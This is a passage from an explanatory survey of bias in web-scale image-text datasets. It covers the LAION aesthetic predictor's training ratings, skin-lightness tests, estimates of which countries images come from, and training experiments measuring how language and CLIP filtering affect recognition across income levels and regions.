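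The museum has few modern works, so Taylor and colleagues also scored 81,444 images from WikiArt, an online art encyclopedia. Nearly all of these works are flat and Western, but their scores still vary widely. The median was 5.97 for cityscapes, 5.90 for portraits and 4.94 for abstract paintings. Of the 384 pictures by Édouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, who painted Paris street scenes, 376 scored 6.5 or higher. Those 376 make up about a sixth of all the WikiArt images that scored that high. One of Picasso's 762 pictures did, and none of Warhol's or Dalí's.

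Taylor and colleagues write that the predictor "could be more accurately described as a measure of photorealism". That description fits the low scores for abstract art, but not the success of Hokusai's prints, which have outlines and areas of flat color, or the failure of Dalí's finely detailed paintings. Subject matter may explain more. All 27 images in their random sample of those scoring at least 6.5, drawn from all three collections, showed nature, a city or people.

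### Whose ratings the predictor learned

To find out where these preferences came from, Taylor and colleagues traced the predictor's development through LAION's announcement, code, datasets and a ten-minute video by Schuhmann. The video doesn't appear in searches, and they found it only through an old message on LAION's Discord server. They call this method trace ethnography, or reconstructing what people did from the records they left.

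The predictor learned from 428,632 images in three datasets.

| | AVA | Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Share of training images | 60% | 34% | 6% |
| Source of images | Photography contest | AI image generators | LAION-5B |
| Raters | Contest website's users | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 LAION volunteers |
| Average ratings per image | 210 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

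Schuhmann's announcement gives 15,000 logo images, not 26,730, and the records don't explain the difference.

AVA's photographs and ratings date from 2002 to 2012 and come from DPChallenge, an English-language contest website. Buschek and Thorp looked up the site's 50 most active reviewers and found that, of the 41 who gave a location, 95% were in the United States, Canada or Europe. Simulacra Aesthetic Captions warns that its raters were also mostly Western, and that their taste leaned towards fantasy and "nerdy" subjects.

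A few people had a large influence. Schuhmann averaged the ratings for each image, so one person's opinion of a generated picture counted as much as the average of 210 votes on a photograph. The 50 most active raters gave 87.4% of the ratings in Simulacra Aesthetic Captions. Those 50 people and the 18 logo raters supplied the ratings for roughly 36% of all the training images.

Averaging also hides disagreement. If half the voters give a photograph 2 and half give it 10, its average is 6, the same as for a picture that everyone rates 6. The AVA paper reports that photographs that divided voters tended to be unconventional, and the dataset includes the full spread of votes for this reason. The paper also warns against taking votes out of context, because contest users judge how well a photograph suits a theme. Pictures for themes such as fear got lower ratings, so the predictor may have learned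 to give frightening or sad pictures low scores however good they are.

Schuhmann made the remaining choices by eye. He tried several networks and kept the linear one because he liked how it ranked LAION's images, although others had slightly lower prediction errors. In the video, he says he used each dataset once because that looked best to his "subjective taste". He also says he can no longer find some of the code, and he asks other people to improve on the work. LAION later reported that a developer called hlky had retrained the predictor with a larger CLIP model, but on the same three sets of ratings.

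Schuhmann chose between the models by his own taste, but every model he compared had learned from other people's ratings. Taylor and colleagues' argument that the predictor was built to the taste of one white Western man is therefore true only of that choice. The records also don't show that men gave most of the ratings, so the link between the raters and the high scores for captions mentioning women is uncertain.

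The explanation for why realistic pictures scored high is stronger, since most of the training images were contest photographs. It's still an inference, because CLIP's own training could also have contributed. A researcher could check by training a separate predictor on each of the three datasets and scoring the museum's images with all of them. If only the predictor trained on AVA gave statues low scores, the contest would be the likely cause. The model is small, so this would take little compute.

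### Changing skin lightness within one photograph

Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, tested whether skin color itself affects the score. Xu made three lighter and three darker versions of each of 210 photographs of real faces, changing only the lightness of the skin. Photographs of different people also differ in pose, lighting and background, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of skin color. The test also covered three other models that people use to rate generated images.

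The LAION predictor usually scored the original photograph higher than lighter or darker versions. Lighter versions did slightly better than darker ones, by 0.032 on Xu's measure of asymmetry. The penalty for changing the photograph was 0.074. Both are small on a ten-point scale, but 339 million LAION pairs score between 4.75 and 5, so small differences can determine whether many images near a cut-off are kept.

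Xu then made other changes to see whether the penalty was specific to skin. Changing the lightness of everything except the skin produced about the same penalty, and blurring the photograph produced one about six times as large. Xu calls this a "fidelity preference", meaning that the predictor scores altered images lower, whatever the alteration. The result doesn't hold for every model. PickScore, for example, gave higher scores to strongly blurred photographs.

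#### Why generated faces gave a different answer

Xu ran the same test on 54 faces from an image generator, and the LAION predictor gave higher scores to darker skin. The asymmetry was −0.211, more than six times as large as for real faces and in the opposite direction. When Xu repeatedly picked the highest-scoring of four versions, the selected skin tones were about one step darker than with random selection, on the six-step scale dermatologists use. The same procedure had no significant effect with real photographs. An audit using only generated faces would therefore have reported a strong preference for darker skin that doesn't appear with real photographs.

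Xu attributes the difference to the way the generator renders skin tones, including changes in composition and lighting. This can't be the whole explanation, because all the versions of a face share one composition. The generated faces also came from only three scenes, and their initial lighting or skin tones may have differed from those of the real faces. The experiment shows that results from generated faces may not apply to photographs, but the reason is uncertain.

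#### Limits of the method

Xu cites another audit that compared matched images of people of different races and found that two of the other models ranked White people highest. A test that changes only skin lightness can't confirm or refute that result, because race also involves hair and facial features.

Xu also checked whether the penalty's size or direction differed among seven racial and ethnic groups. Xu found no reliable difference for the LAION predictor, but with 30 faces per group, the test could have missed a moderate one.

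The method doesn't work for every trait. When Xu stretched or narrowed people's bodies in generated images, scores fell as the distortion increased and had almost no relationship with body width. The test therefore couldn't show whether the predictor scores larger and smaller people differently.

#### Two different questions

Xu's results are compatible with those of Taylor and colleagues, because skin lightness can have almost no effect on a filter's scores even when the filter removes most pictures of a group. As with stock photos and the CLIP filter, one group may have more of the kinds of pictures that pass, such as landscapes and professional portraits. An audit of existing images, like the one by Taylor and colleagues, would detect the resulting gap in pass rates, which Xu's test would miss.

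Taylor and colleagues' method is therefore better for showing a curator what a cut-off will remove, provided the audit uses the cut-off the curator plans to apply. Xu's method is more useful for finding the cause. If the score changes when only one feature of a photograph changes, the predictor needs correcting. If it doesn't, the curator should look at what kinds of pictures each group has in the candidate pool.

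## Measuring which countries a dataset's images come from

Web datasets rarely record where their images come from, so curators who suspect that a dataset neglects part of the world usually have to estimate the countries from indirect signals. This is called geo-profiling. The signals can point to different countries because they locate different things. If a travel agency in Paris posts a photograph of a Kenyan beach on a website hosted in Ireland, the camera was in Kenya, the writer in France and the server in Ireland.

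### Comparing the signals

| Signal | What it locates | Coverage | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geotag | The camera | About half of one large Flickr collection, but under 1% of a web crawl | Many tags lack a precise position |
| Country domain, such as .jp | The website | Only sites that use one | Sites show pictures from abroad |
| Server location | The server | About 77% of pairs in one sample | Sites often use servers abroad |
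| Caption | The place the writer names | About 40–45% of captions for everyday objects | Writers leave out places they take for granted |
| Image content | The place the picture resembles | Every image, in principle | Wrong guesses, especially for poorer countries and indoor scenes |

A geotag gives the coordinates where someone took a photograph. Geotags are common on Flickr. *YFCC100M* (2015) reports coordinates, from GPS or from the user, for 48.4 million photographs in its collection of about 100 million Flickr photographs and videos. Geotags are rare in web crawls. In their privacy audit, Hong and colleagues found location tags in about 102,000 CommonPool images, less than 1% of even the smallest pool, and only 28.6% of those tags gave a precise position. One reason geotags are so rare there is that Facebook and Instagram remove them from uploaded photographs (*Image-Based Geolocation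 Using Large Vision-Language Models*, 2024).

Server locations are much easier to get. In their filter audit, Hong and colleagues found one for about 77% of the pairs they sampled, but a server's location is weak evidence of where a photo was taken.

A model can also predict the country from the image itself. Basu and colleagues tested this on LAION images whose captions name a place, treating that place as the right answer. The most precise of the five models had a precision of 0.77 (the share of its country labels that were correct) and a recall of 0.61 (the share of images for which it found the right country). Giving it the caption as well raised these to 0.97 and 0.85. Accuracy also depended on the subject. GeoCLIP, a program built to locate photographs, identified the right country for 60% of images of hills and 55% of roads, but only 20% of kitchens and 10% of jewelry.

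Large commercial models locate photographs better, but running them on millions of images is expensive, and nobody has a web dataset with known locations to check them against. Their mistakes may also be systematic. *GeoBiaset* (2026) reviews tests in which models did much worse on African images and tended to guess richer countries. *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025) tested four models on 1,200 Google Street View images and found lower accuracy in developing and less populous cities. A profile based on such guesses would assign some African photographs to Europe or North America, making African images seem even rarer in the dataset than they are.

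### Early measurements

*No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern et al., 2017) used web addresses and surrounding text to identify which countries the images in two older datasets came from. This worked for about 2 million of the 9 million images in Open Images, and for a smaller share of the 14 million in the full ImageNet.

The United States supplied over 32% of the located images in Open Images and about 45% of those in ImageNet. China supplied about 1% of each and India about 2%, although the two countries have more than a third of the world's people. The exact shares are uncertain because the clues used to locate images may work better for some countries than for others, but only a huge error could explain the gap between China's 1% and its share of the world's population.

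Shankar and colleagues also asked people in Hyderabad to find web pictures from their own communities. A classifier trained on ImageNet often labeled their pictures of Indian bridegrooms as chain mail.

*REVISE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that searches an image dataset for unusual patterns in its objects, people and places. The user has to supply country labels or coordinates because the tool doesn't infer locations. The team got locations for some COCO images by querying Flickr.

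REVISE can also show how a dataset portrays a country. In YFCC100M, "wildlife" made up 86 times as large a share of the tags for Kiribati as for other countries, and "mosque" 30 times as large a share for Iran. Wang and colleagues estimated that visitors rather than locals took most of the photographs in about 47% of the 196 countries, mostly in developing regions. They based this partly on tags in a foreign language, which are an imperfect clue because a Kenyan photographer, for example, may write in English to reach more people, and English is an official language in Kenya anyway. They found no notable visual difference between locals' and tourists' pictures.

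### Reading countries from captions

Neither approach was designed for datasets with billions of captions and almost no geotags. Basu and colleagues developed a method for these and applied it to the English part of Re-LAION-5B, DataComp-1B and Conceptual 12M, the larger successor to Conceptual Captions. It has six steps:

1. Choose 20 everyday things, such as houses, kitchens, roads, beaches, hotels and flags.
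2. For each one, sample up to a million pairs whose captions contain the word.
3. Ask Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to extract the main place name from each caption, if there is one.
4. Look up the name in GeoNames, a gazetteer (a database of place names), and retrieve the ten closest matches with their countries.
5. Give the model the caption and these matches, and ask it for the country.
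6. Discard pairs in which an image classifier can't find the object.

For the caption "Rules for using the toilet in Sochi", the model extracts "Sochi", finds it in the gazetteer and outputs "Russia". A gazetteer alone often isn't enough, because "Cambridge" could be in Britain or the United States, and "Buffalo" could be a city or an animal. In these cases the model has to use the rest of the caption.

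The last step removes pictures that don't show the object, such as a picture that shows only a house's owners but has a caption mentioning the house. Basu and colleagues trained a classifier for each object on images that people had labeled. The classifiers reached an F1 score of 0.88, where F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Using CLIP directly to check for the object gave 0.69.

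They checked the country predictions on three sets of text:

| Test text | Items | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real LAION captions, labeled by hand | 5,000 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Captions with place names swapped in from GeoNames | About 57,000 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Wikipedia sentences about ten countries with low GDP | 1,665 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The GeoNames test is somewhat easy because the method looks up places in the same database that supplied the answers. The Wikipedia test is more reassuring because it includes cities in countries such as Botswana, Tajikistan and Kiribati, and the method did about as well there as on ordinary captions. However, Wikipedia sentences are cleaner than alt-text, which may make them easier for the method.

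The choice of method can change the result substantially. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* counts captions that contain a country's name or adjective. By that count, China comes first with 1.78 million images, France second, the United States third and the United Kingdom eleventh. Basu and colleagues found that the United States and the United Kingdom were the two most common countries in all three English datasets. The studies cover different captions, but the simple count also misses every caption that says "Ohio" or "London" without naming the country. It may also include captions where the word describes an object, such as china plates or French windows. Only 24% of the "China" images contained a person the software could label as male or female, compared with 36% of the American ones, which would fit some of the "China" captions being about porcelain.

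### Where the images come from

Across the three English datasets, Basu and colleagues traced 48.0% of the located samples to the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. South America accounted for 1.8% and Africa for 3.8%. Africa has almost a fifth of the world's people, about five times its share of these samples.

The table gives each continent's percentage of located samples, averaged over the objects studied. The last four columns come from Re-LAION's captions in other languages.

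| Continent | Re-LAION, English | DataComp-1B | Conceptual 12M | Spanish | Greek | Japanese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 42.8 | 33.6 | 36.9 | 18.0 | 20.2 | 14.7 | 2.8 |
| Europe | 30.8 | 39.2 | 28.6 | 40.9 | 47.4 | 10.3 | 3.0 |
| Asia | 16.7 | 17.4 | 22.0 | 11.0 | 21.6 | 70.4 | 92.6 |
| Oceania | 4.4 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Africa | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
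| South America | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 26.4 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The three English datasets have a similar mix of countries, even though Google used its own crawler for Conceptual 12M. Twelve of the 15 most common countries are the same in all three, and each dataset's top 15 account for between 70.8% and 77.2% of its located captions. A curator therefore can't expect to fix the imbalance by mixing these datasets.

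The number of images from a country had a correlation of 0.82 with its GDP, the total size of its economy. In Re-LAION, the correlation was only 0.26 with population and 0.22 with GDP per person, so neither a large population nor high incomes alone predict many images. For images of houses, however, the correlation with total GDP was only 0.28. Europe supplied 60.8% of these images, perhaps because property sites in a few countries publish so many listings.

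Adding a language mainly adds pictures from places where people speak it. South America's share rises from 1.6% in English captions to 26.4% in Spanish ones. But Europe has the largest share of the Spanish captions, although only about one in ten native Spanish speakers lives there. Africa's share doesn't exceed 3.8% in any of the four languages. French, Arabic or Swahili captions would be a better test of whether adding languages can raise it.

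The multilingual results are less certain than the English ones. Basu and colleagues translated the captions into English before looking for places, so translation errors could affect which countries they identified. For Hindi, only five of the 20 objects had enough captions, and four of those were houses, apartments, bedrooms and hotels.

### Comparing the shares with the real world

An equal number of images from every country wouldn't be a sensible target for most objects. Landlocked countries have no seaside beaches, and Monaco has few roads. Basu and colleagues therefore compared each country's share of the captions with its share of the real objects:

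ratio = share of located captions ÷ share of the world's objects

They called a country overrepresented if this ratio was at least 1.5, and underrepresented if it was below 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Suppose a country has 2% of the world's hotels. It is underrepresented if it supplies less than 2% / 1.5, or about 1.3%, of the located hotel captions, and overrepresented if it supplies at least 3%. In a sample of 10,000 located hotel captions, that means fewer than 134 or at least 300.

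Averaged over eight objects in Re-LAION, 33.8% of countries were underrepresented and 32.4% were overrepresented. The figures were 37.3% and 21.0% for hotels, and 47.5% and 14.5% for houses. The United States was consistently overrepresented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often underrepresented.

These percentages give every country equal weight regardless of population, so Tuvalu counts as much as India. Results for small countries can also depend on a handful of captions. A country with 0.01% of the world's hotels should have one caption in a sample of 10,000, so one extra caption would make it overrepresented.

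Some of the real-world figures are also poor substitutes for a count of objects. The number of households is a reasonable guide to the number of houses, and the length of the road network is a reasonable guide to roads. But Basu and colleagues used average elevation for mountains, which doesn't account for a country's size. They used exports for jewelry and vehicles per person for cars. Jewelry had by far the highest share of overrepresented countries, 70.8%, but this may only be because a few countries dominate the export trade.

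### What captions leave out

More than half of the captions name no place: 55.1% in Re-LAION's English part, 57.6% in DataComp-1B, 58.0% in Conceptual 12M and 60.3% in the other languages. In Re-LAION, 12.8% of English captions about islands name no place, compared with 83.0% of those about kitchens and 87.9% of those about toilets. The profile is therefore much better evidence about islands and hotels than about the insides of people's homes.

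Captions that name no place could change the overall shares, but they would have to differ greatly from the rest to overturn the finding about Africa. About 45% of the English Re-LAION captions name a place, and 3.7% of those places are African, so about 1.7% of all the captions name an African place. For Africa's true share to be 10%, about 15% of the images whose captions name no place would have to come from there, four times the rate among those whose captions do.

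Caption writers also tend to omit a place they take for granted. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images of American kitchens and 100 of Kenyan ones. If 10% of the American captions and 50% of the Kenyan ones name a place, the method will find 100 American kitchens and 50 Kenyan ones, and a ratio of 10:1 will look like 2:1. The method could also overstate the ratio if Kenyan captions name a place less often than American ones. A furniture shop in Nairobi has no more reason to write "Kenya" than a shop in Ohio has to write "United States", while a tourist or a stock photographer probably would name the country. The located images would then show Kenya mostly as outsiders see it.

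Even a caption that names a place may not show where the picture was taken. Basu and colleagues list "Wooden Framed HOME American Flag" as a caption with a location. The caption correctly identifies the flag's country, but the maker could have photographed it anywhere.

To estimate how much these problems matter, an auditor could sample captions that don't name a place and look for other clues to the country, such as the website's address or street signs in the picture. If each country's share of this sample is similar to its share of the captions that do name a place, the profile is probably sound.

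### The crawl or the filter

All three English datasets had already been filtered when Basu and colleagues profiled them. Their results describe the data a model would train on, but they can't show whether African images were rare on the crawled web or were removed by a filter. An African share of 3.7% after filtering implies the same share of the candidate pool if African pairs passed at the average rate, and 7.4% if they passed at half that rate.

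LAION's rejected pairs are no longer available, but for DataComp-1B a researcher could run the same method on CommonPool and compare the results. The comparison should start with English captions only. Otherwise the researcher might mistake images removed by DataComp-1B's language rule for images removed by its CLIP filter.

### More images, less variety

A country can have many images that all look alike. Basu and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different images a collection contains:

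Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The λ values are the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between the images, divided by the number of images. When a collection contains only copies of a few completely different pictures, each λ is one picture's share of the collection. Two copies of a fjord picture and two of a market picture give shares of 0.5 and 0.5, and a score of 2. Three fjords and one market give a score of about 1.75. Four identical pictures score 1, and four completely different ones score 4.

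Countries with more images in a dataset usually have more varied images, but there are many exceptions. Across countries, the correlation between the number of images and their variety averaged 0.54 in Re-LAION and 0.67 in DataComp-1B. Re-LAION has 715 road images from Norway and 274 from Mexico, for example, but Norway's variety score is 8.82 and Mexico's is 13.98. The Norwegian images mostly show roads through scenery, while the Mexican ones also include people and cars.

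A country's images can score high on variety without representing it fairly. Many of the Mexican captions mention police and migrants, so part of the variety seems to come from news about crime and the border. Errors can also raise the score. When Basu and colleagues generated images of kitchens, the Moroccan ones scored higher than the American ones, partly because some of the Moroccan images didn't show a kitchen. The researchers measured similarity with CLIP, so the score leaves out differences that CLIP doesn't capture.

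### Imbalance within India

National totals can also hide which parts of a country the pictures show. In *IndicFairFace*, Mohsin, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a set of face images balanced across India's 28 states and 8 union territories. They first searched Wikimedia Commons, a free image library, for people linked to each state by birth, home, work, education or political office.

This search produced 2,362 images for Maharashtra and two for Sikkim, a small Himalayan state. Population explains part of the gap, but Bihar has nearly as many people and only 119 images. Maharashtra includes Mumbai, the center of the Hindi film industry, and the search would count actors who moved there for work. Mohsin and colleagues filled the gaps with web searches and altered copies until they had 100 men and 100 women for each state and territory.

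In one test, several CLIP-type models retrieved the images that best matched "Indian person". For most of the models, Rajasthan, Uttar Pradesh, Tamil Nadu, Gujarat and the territory of Puducherry supplied 45–50% of the top 500, compared with 14% under an equal split among India's states and territories. States such as Nagaland, Mizoram and Sikkim typically had one to three images each, while an equal split would have given them about 14.

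This test measures the models, not their training data, and its results don't simply follow the number of pictures available online. Maharashtra isn't among the five leading places, and Rajasthan had only 137 images on Wikimedia. Captions may partly explain this. A film star's photograph is usually captioned with the star's name, while a tourist's portrait of a man in Rajasthan may well be captioned "Indian". An auditor could investigate this by counting captions by state as well as by country, since GeoNames also records each place's state.

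## Testing whether filtering harms the trained model

An audit can show that a filter removed most of a country's pictures, but not that this made the trained model worse at recognizing what was in them. The remaining pictures may be enough, or the model might have done badly on those things even without the filter. To find out, researchers have to train models with and without the filter and compare them.

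### The accuracy gap between rich and poor homes

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) provided early evidence of a gap. It tested six object-recognition systems on an early version of Dollar Street, with photographs from 264 homes in 54 countries. Five were commercial services from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and the sixth was a model trained only on public data. Each system gave up to five labels per photograph, and people judged whether any label matched the object.

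All six systems were less accurate on photographs from poorer homes. On average, accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for households living on less than $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500, and about 15 points lower for photographs from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for those from the United States. All six labeled a photograph of soap in a Nepalese home "food".

DeVries and colleagues suggested that training data was to blame, because it had few pictures from Africa, India, China and Southeast Asia, and because its makers usually started from a list of English words. When they searched Flickr for the same nouns in English and Hindi, they got visibly different pictures.

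Their test couldn't confirm this explanation. The systems differed in much more than their data, and the photographs from poor homes may be harder to recognize. Some of the labels are also debatable, because Dollar Street sometimes names an object by its use. A "refrigerator" in a poor home may be a set of pots that keep things cool. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) gives the example of a straw mat labeled "bed", and adds the object's ordinary name and a description of its function to each image. Under the original labels, the correct answer "straw mat" counts as an error. For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), annotators recorded how about 14,000 of the photographs differ from typical ones in pose, size, style and how much of the object is hidden. Any of these differences could lower accuracy, regardless of the training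 data.

### Training models that differ only in their data

A controlled experiment avoids most of these problems. Researchers take one pool of image-text pairs, make one training set with the filter and another without it, and train the same model design on each for the same number of examples. They test both models on the same photographs with the same labels. Hard photographs and bad labels therefore affect both models equally, and any difference in accuracy comes from the training data or from chance. Repeating each training run with different random starting values shows how large the chance differences are.

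For each group of photographs, the comparison gives

effect of the filter = accuracy with the filter − accuracy without it

The change in the income gap is the filter's effect on accuracy for the richest homes minus its effect for the poorest. If a filter lowers accuracy from 65% to 64% for the richest homes and from 35% to 31% for the poorest, the effects are −1 and −4 points, so the gap grows by 3 points.

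Filtering also makes the training set smaller. To separate the effect of removing certain pictures from the effect of having fewer pictures, researchers can compare a model trained on the filtered set with one trained on a random sample of the unfiltered set of the same size.

### English captions or the whole world's

Pouget and colleagues used this approach to test the language filter. Their model was SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP that learns from each combination of image and text separately. They trained it on three versions of Google's WebLI data:

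- **English only:** the pairs with English captions.
- **Global:** pairs from the whole dataset, with captions in their original languages.
- **Global, translated:** the same images as the global version, with all captions machine-translated into English.

Three models were trained on each version, and each model processed 10 billion examples. The table gives average accuracy in percent, and the last column compares the translated version with the English-only one.

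| Test | English only | Global | Global, translated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks from 84 countries | 43.84 | 46.18 | 49.46 | +5.62 |
| Dollar Street | 48.52 | 48.82 | 49.96 | +1.44 |
| GeoDE | 91.82 | 92.00 | 92.84 | +1.02 |
| MaRVL concepts | 68.30 | 69.09 | 69.96 | +1.66 |
| ImageNet | 70.36 | 66.81 | 68.23 | −2.13 |
| COCO, finding the caption | 59.28 | 55.81 | 54.00 | −5.28 |
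| COCO, finding the image | 42.91 | 38.09 | 37.78 | −5.13 |

All the differences in the last column are statistically significant. The landmark errors show that the English-only models lacked knowledge of some landmarks. One model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for Toronto's CN Tower, and São Paulo's cathedral for a basilica in Montreal.

Dropping the language filter without translating the captions raised the Dollar Street result by only 0.3 points, which is less than the variation between runs. This is probably because the test uses English category names, while much of the global model's training text was in other languages.

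On Dollar Street, the English-only models recognized 62.4% of objects in the richest quarter of homes and 29.9% in the poorest, a gap of 32.5 points. With translated global data, the gap was 27.4 points, so the English filter accounts for about a sixth of the gap in this experiment. The global data raised accuracy for Africa and South America but lowered it for North America and Europe.

MaRVL accuracy rose for the Indonesian, Turkish and Mandarin parts but stayed about the same for Tamil and Swahili, so not every underrepresented region gained. The crawl may have contained too little material in those two languages. Swahili pages, for example, are far rarer on the web than Indonesian ones.

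A test set with pictures from many countries can also fail to reveal the effect. On XM3600, which has pictures from 36 language regions, the three versions matched images with English captions about equally well. Pouget and colleagues looked at the pictures and concluded that tourists had probably taken most of those from non-Western countries. Cars appeared in 12 of the 100 pictures from the Arab world.

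The English-only set was a subset of the global one, so its models saw fewer different images. Some of their disadvantage may therefore come from the amount of data rather than the language. *WAON*, the paper on the Japanese dataset, ruled out a difference in the amount of data in a similar comparison. It applied the same filter to the two native sets of Japanese captions and the translated one, kept the same number of pairs from each, and gave two existing models the same amount of further training on each set. On tests of Japanese items, models trained on either native set clearly did better than those trained on the translated one, so the origin of the pairs matters even when size and filter are the same.

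### Guessing the country from a few examples

Pouget and colleagues also introduced few-shot geolocation, a test of whether a model's image vectors contain information about place. They freeze the image encoder, take 5, 10 or 25 photographs per country, and fit a simple classifier that predicts the country from the vector. The classifier is a table of weights W, chosen to minimize

‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²

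Each row of X is one photograph's vector. The matching row of Y has a 1 for the right country and a 0 for every other country. The second term, controlled by λ, penalizes large weights, which matters when there are few examples. A formula gives the best weights directly, W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, where I is the identity matrix, so the test needs very little computation. For a new photograph, the classifier picks the country with the highest score.

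These are the accuracies with 25 examples per place, in percent:

| Test | English only | Global | Global, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street, country | 24.4 | 30.1 | 29.2 |
| XM3600, country | 26.0 | 34.8 | 33.9 |
| GeoDE, country | 23.2 | 37.1 | 36.5 |
| GeoDE, one of six regions | 38.9 | 49.6 | 50.4 |

The differences are much larger than for recognizing objects. The untranslated global model does as well as the translated one on this test, which uses no text. This supports the idea that English category names lowered the untranslated model's score on Dollar Street.

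A model that can distinguish pictures of Kenya from pictures of Norway may still fail to recognize a Kenyan stove. It may also be relying on the people in the picture. *GeoBiaset* tested this with three larger multimodal models by inserting a person into the foreground of a scene. The share of pictures that the models placed within 2,500 km of the correct location fell by 12.8 to 15.7 points. The person may have covered useful clues, but the errors also tended to go in particular directions, which suggests that the models relied partly on the person's appearance. A higher geolocation score is therefore good evidence that a filter removed information about places, but only an object recognition test shows whether the model works better for people who live in them.

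### Separating quality from language

Pouget and colleagues repeated part of their experiment after removing about 60% of the data with a filter that scores how well each image matches its text. The translated global data still outperformed the English-only data on Dollar Street, 48.3% to 46.1%. Because both sets went through the same filter, this result does not show whether the filter itself does harm.

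Wang and colleagues tested whether filtering harms the trained model by training the same model design on three sets of 5 billion image-text pairs, each drawn from their 100 billion. The first was a random sample of English pairs, the second contained English pairs selected by CLIP, and the third contained pairs selected by a classifier they had trained on the raw web data to recognize matching images and texts.

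The random set and the CLIP-filtered set are both in English, which matters because CLIP gives English captions higher scores than captions in other languages. If Wang and colleagues had compared a CLIP-filtered set with the raw multilingual data, they couldn't have separated the effect of losing other languages from the effect of losing low-scoring English pairs. The sets are also the same size, so no model was trained on more varied data just because its set was larger. The classifier-filtered set is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on multilingual data and don't describe the set it selected as English, so the results for that set may partly reflect a different mix of languages.

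The table shows accuracy in percent after 30 billion training examples, converted from their error rates. The last two rows show few-shot geolocation with 10 examples per country.

| Test | Random English | CLIP-filtered | Classifier-filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.7 | 76.1 | 73.6 |
| COCO, finding the caption | 63.0 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| Dollar Street | 50.6 | 48.6 | 52.9 |
| GeoDE | 93.8 | 92.8 | 92.5 |
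| Landmarks | 55.8 | 53.6 | 29.8 |
| Dollar Street, country | 27.5 | 17.2 | 12.2 |
| GeoDE, country | 31.2 | 21.8 | 13.2 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that both filters hurt cultural diversity. Most of these tests support that, but the classifier raised accuracy on Dollar Street for every income group. It also almost halved landmark accuracy, perhaps because it rejected captions that consist mainly of a name. Two filters with the same purpose can therefore remove quite different data.

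Their results by income show why the accuracy gap between the richest and poorest homes is a poor measure on its own. The CLIP filter narrowed the gap from 32.7 to 30.1 points, but only because accuracy fell by 3.4 points for the richest homes and by 0.8 for the poorest. Reporting only the gap would make this filter look like an improvement for poor households.

The paper reports one model per training set, so small differences could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues tested each model at five points during training, which helps show which differences are reliable. The CLIP-filtered model was worse at identifying countries every time. On landmarks, it was ahead at the first four points and behind only at the last, so it is much less certain that filtering harms performance there.

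### What a team sees on ImageNet and COCO

Suppose a team compares the random English set with the CLIP-filtered one using only ImageNet and COCO. The model trained on the CLIP-filtered set scores 0.4 points higher on ImageNet and 3.0 higher on COCO, so the team adopts the filter. The team can't see from these scores that the model got worse at identifying household objects and lost about a third of its ability to tell countries apart. If the team then tries more filters and keeps whichever scores best, both abilities may decline further.

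Some methods optimize the filter for a specific target. *Filter Like You Test* (2025) trains a filter to pick the examples most useful for a chosen task, which in its main experiments is the ImageNet training set. The software agents studied by Kang and colleagues also tune their filters to the overall DataComp score. That score already includes Dollar Street and GeoDE, so reporting results on those two datasets by income and region would take almost no extra work.

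### From 10 billion to 100 billion pairs

Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of removing pairs at random. They compared models trained on the full 100 billion pairs with models trained on random samples of 10 billion and 1 billion. Every model trained on 100 billion examples, so pairs in the smaller samples were repeated. Going from 10 to 100 billion pairs made a significant difference on the cultural tests (p = 0.002) but not on established tests such as ImageNet and COCO (p = 0.9).

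The table shows the accuracy of the largest model in percent.

| Test | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| COCO, finding the caption | 58.0 | 57.5 |
| Dollar Street | 51.4 | 52.7 |
| Landmarks | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Dollar Street, country | 40.9 | 46.3 |
| XM3600, finding the Telugu caption | 26.9 | 34.7 |
| XM3600, finding the Maori caption | 1.1 | 0.8 |

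Removing examples at random keeps a dataset's proportions the same, but it can leave too few examples of a rare subject for a model to learn from. A random tenth of a web dataset still has many images of dogs but few Telugu captions. Maori captions seem to be too rare to learn from even in the full dataset.

More data changed the income gap only slightly, narrowing it by 0.9 points for the smallest and largest models and widening it by 0.6 points for the middle one. Wang and colleagues' claim that scale reduces disparities has better support from the regional gap in GeoDE, which shrank for all three models.

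Training on more data also did little to change the models' associations with gender. When it had to label random ImageNet pictures "Male" or "Female", the largest model chose "Male" 85.0% of the time after training on 10 billion pairs and 86.6% after 100 billion. It also still linked men and women with different occupations, in pairs such as "secretary" and "manager". One would expect this if the larger crawl has the same imbalance as the smaller one.

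Changing the mix of data appears to work better. For *SigLIP 2* (2025), Google researchers balanced how often men and women appear and which occupations appear with them. On a similar test, a model of the same size preferred "men" about 57% of the time, down from about 85.5%. They also changed the training method, so the balancing may not account for all of the improvement. Even the CLIP filter helped on this measure, leaving the model 14 points from an even split, compared with 31 for the random English model. A filter can therefore reduce one bias while making the model worse at something else.

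### The case for filtering

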